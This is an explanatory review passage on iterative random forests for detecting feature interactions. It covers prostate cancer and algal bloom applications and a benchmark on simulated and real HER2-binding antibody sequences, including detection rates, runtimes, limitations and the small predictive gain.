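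*Identifying proteomic risk factors for overall, aggressive, and early onset prostate cancer* describes a gene network that separates benign prostate tissue from the most abnormal tumour tissue. The researchers required stability and precision scores above 0.8, while Basu and colleagues used a stability threshold of 0.5. The researchers describe these requirements as criteria for a credible forest, although iRF calculates both scores for individual interactions. A set of genes can meet them because all the genes are more active in tumours, even if their effects are only additive.

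Researchers have also used the method outside genetics. *A novel random forest approach to revealing interactions and controls on chlorophyll* applies it to blooms of microscopic algae in coastal water, with chlorophyll concentration as the outcome.

### An outside benchmark on antibodies

The most informative independent evaluation is *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oslo study that compared iRF with six other methods for finding interactions. A single PubMed search for uses of iRF from 2025 and 2026 returned only this study, though preprint servers may hold others.

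Antibodies are proteins that bind to foreign molecules, and much of their specificity depends on one short stretch of amino acids. Minotto and colleagues simulated stretches of 15 amino acids and gave the methods they tested about 215 yes-or-no features of each stretch, such as "glycine at position 8". They inserted a chosen combination of amino acids into some stretches and made binding depend on this combination and on five single amino acids. They defined an interaction as a departure from additivity in the log-odds of binding. For each setting, they generated 100 datasets and counted how often each method ranked the true interaction first.

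When a pair was inserted into 20% of the sequences, most methods ranked it first in more than 80 of the 100 datasets, even with 1,000 sequences. Triples were much harder to find. With 1,000 sequences, only Monte Carlo logic regression, which searches directly for AND and OR rules, found the triple reliably. All the methods improved with 10,000 sequences. When iRF missed the triple, its top result was often one of the pairs within it.

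Monte Carlo logic regression, the best method for larger combinations, took about 60 hours with 10,000 sequences. With 100,000 sequences, iRF did not finish in under 100 hours. Only two of the seven methods did, a regression method limited to pairs and a neural network method.

The methods usually did best when the inserted pair was in 10% or 20% of the sequences, and worse when it was in half of them. Suppose the pair is threonine at positions 5 and 6, and each occurs by chance in 10% of unaltered sequences. If the researchers insert the pair into half of the sequences, 92% of those with threonine at position 5 also have it at position 6, so including the second position adds little information. If they insert it into 20%, the figure falls to 74%, and the second position adds more.

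The simulations were also favourable because, by default, the interaction was eight times as strong as a single amino acid's effect and few outcomes were random. Every dataset contained a real interaction, so the benchmark does not show how often iRF reports one when none exists. It also left out error-controlled methods such as Diamond.

Minotto and colleagues then ran the methods on 45,361 real antibody sequences, about a third of which bind to HER2, a protein that some breast cancers produce in excess. The ten highest-ranked sets from iRF included the triple of glycine at position 8, alanine at 11 and phenylalanine at 12. At least one other method found each of the three pairs within it. Agreement between different algorithms usefully supplements iRF's bootstrap, which changes the data but not the method. It does not protect against measurement errors, because all seven methods used the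 same measurements.

The interactions added little to prediction. A logistic regression with only separate effects had an AUROC of 0.88 on held-out sequences, and adding the interactions from all the methods raised it to 0.89. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.77 to 0.79. A neural network that other researchers had trained on the data reached 0.91 and 0.83 on the same two measures.

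Minotto and colleagues did not test the triple in the laboratory, and no group outside Yu's collaborators appears to have published a laboratory test of any interaction that iRF proposed. The triple would be convenient to test by making eight versions of one antibody, one for each combination of the three amino acids being present or replaced, and measuring how tightly each binds to HER2.
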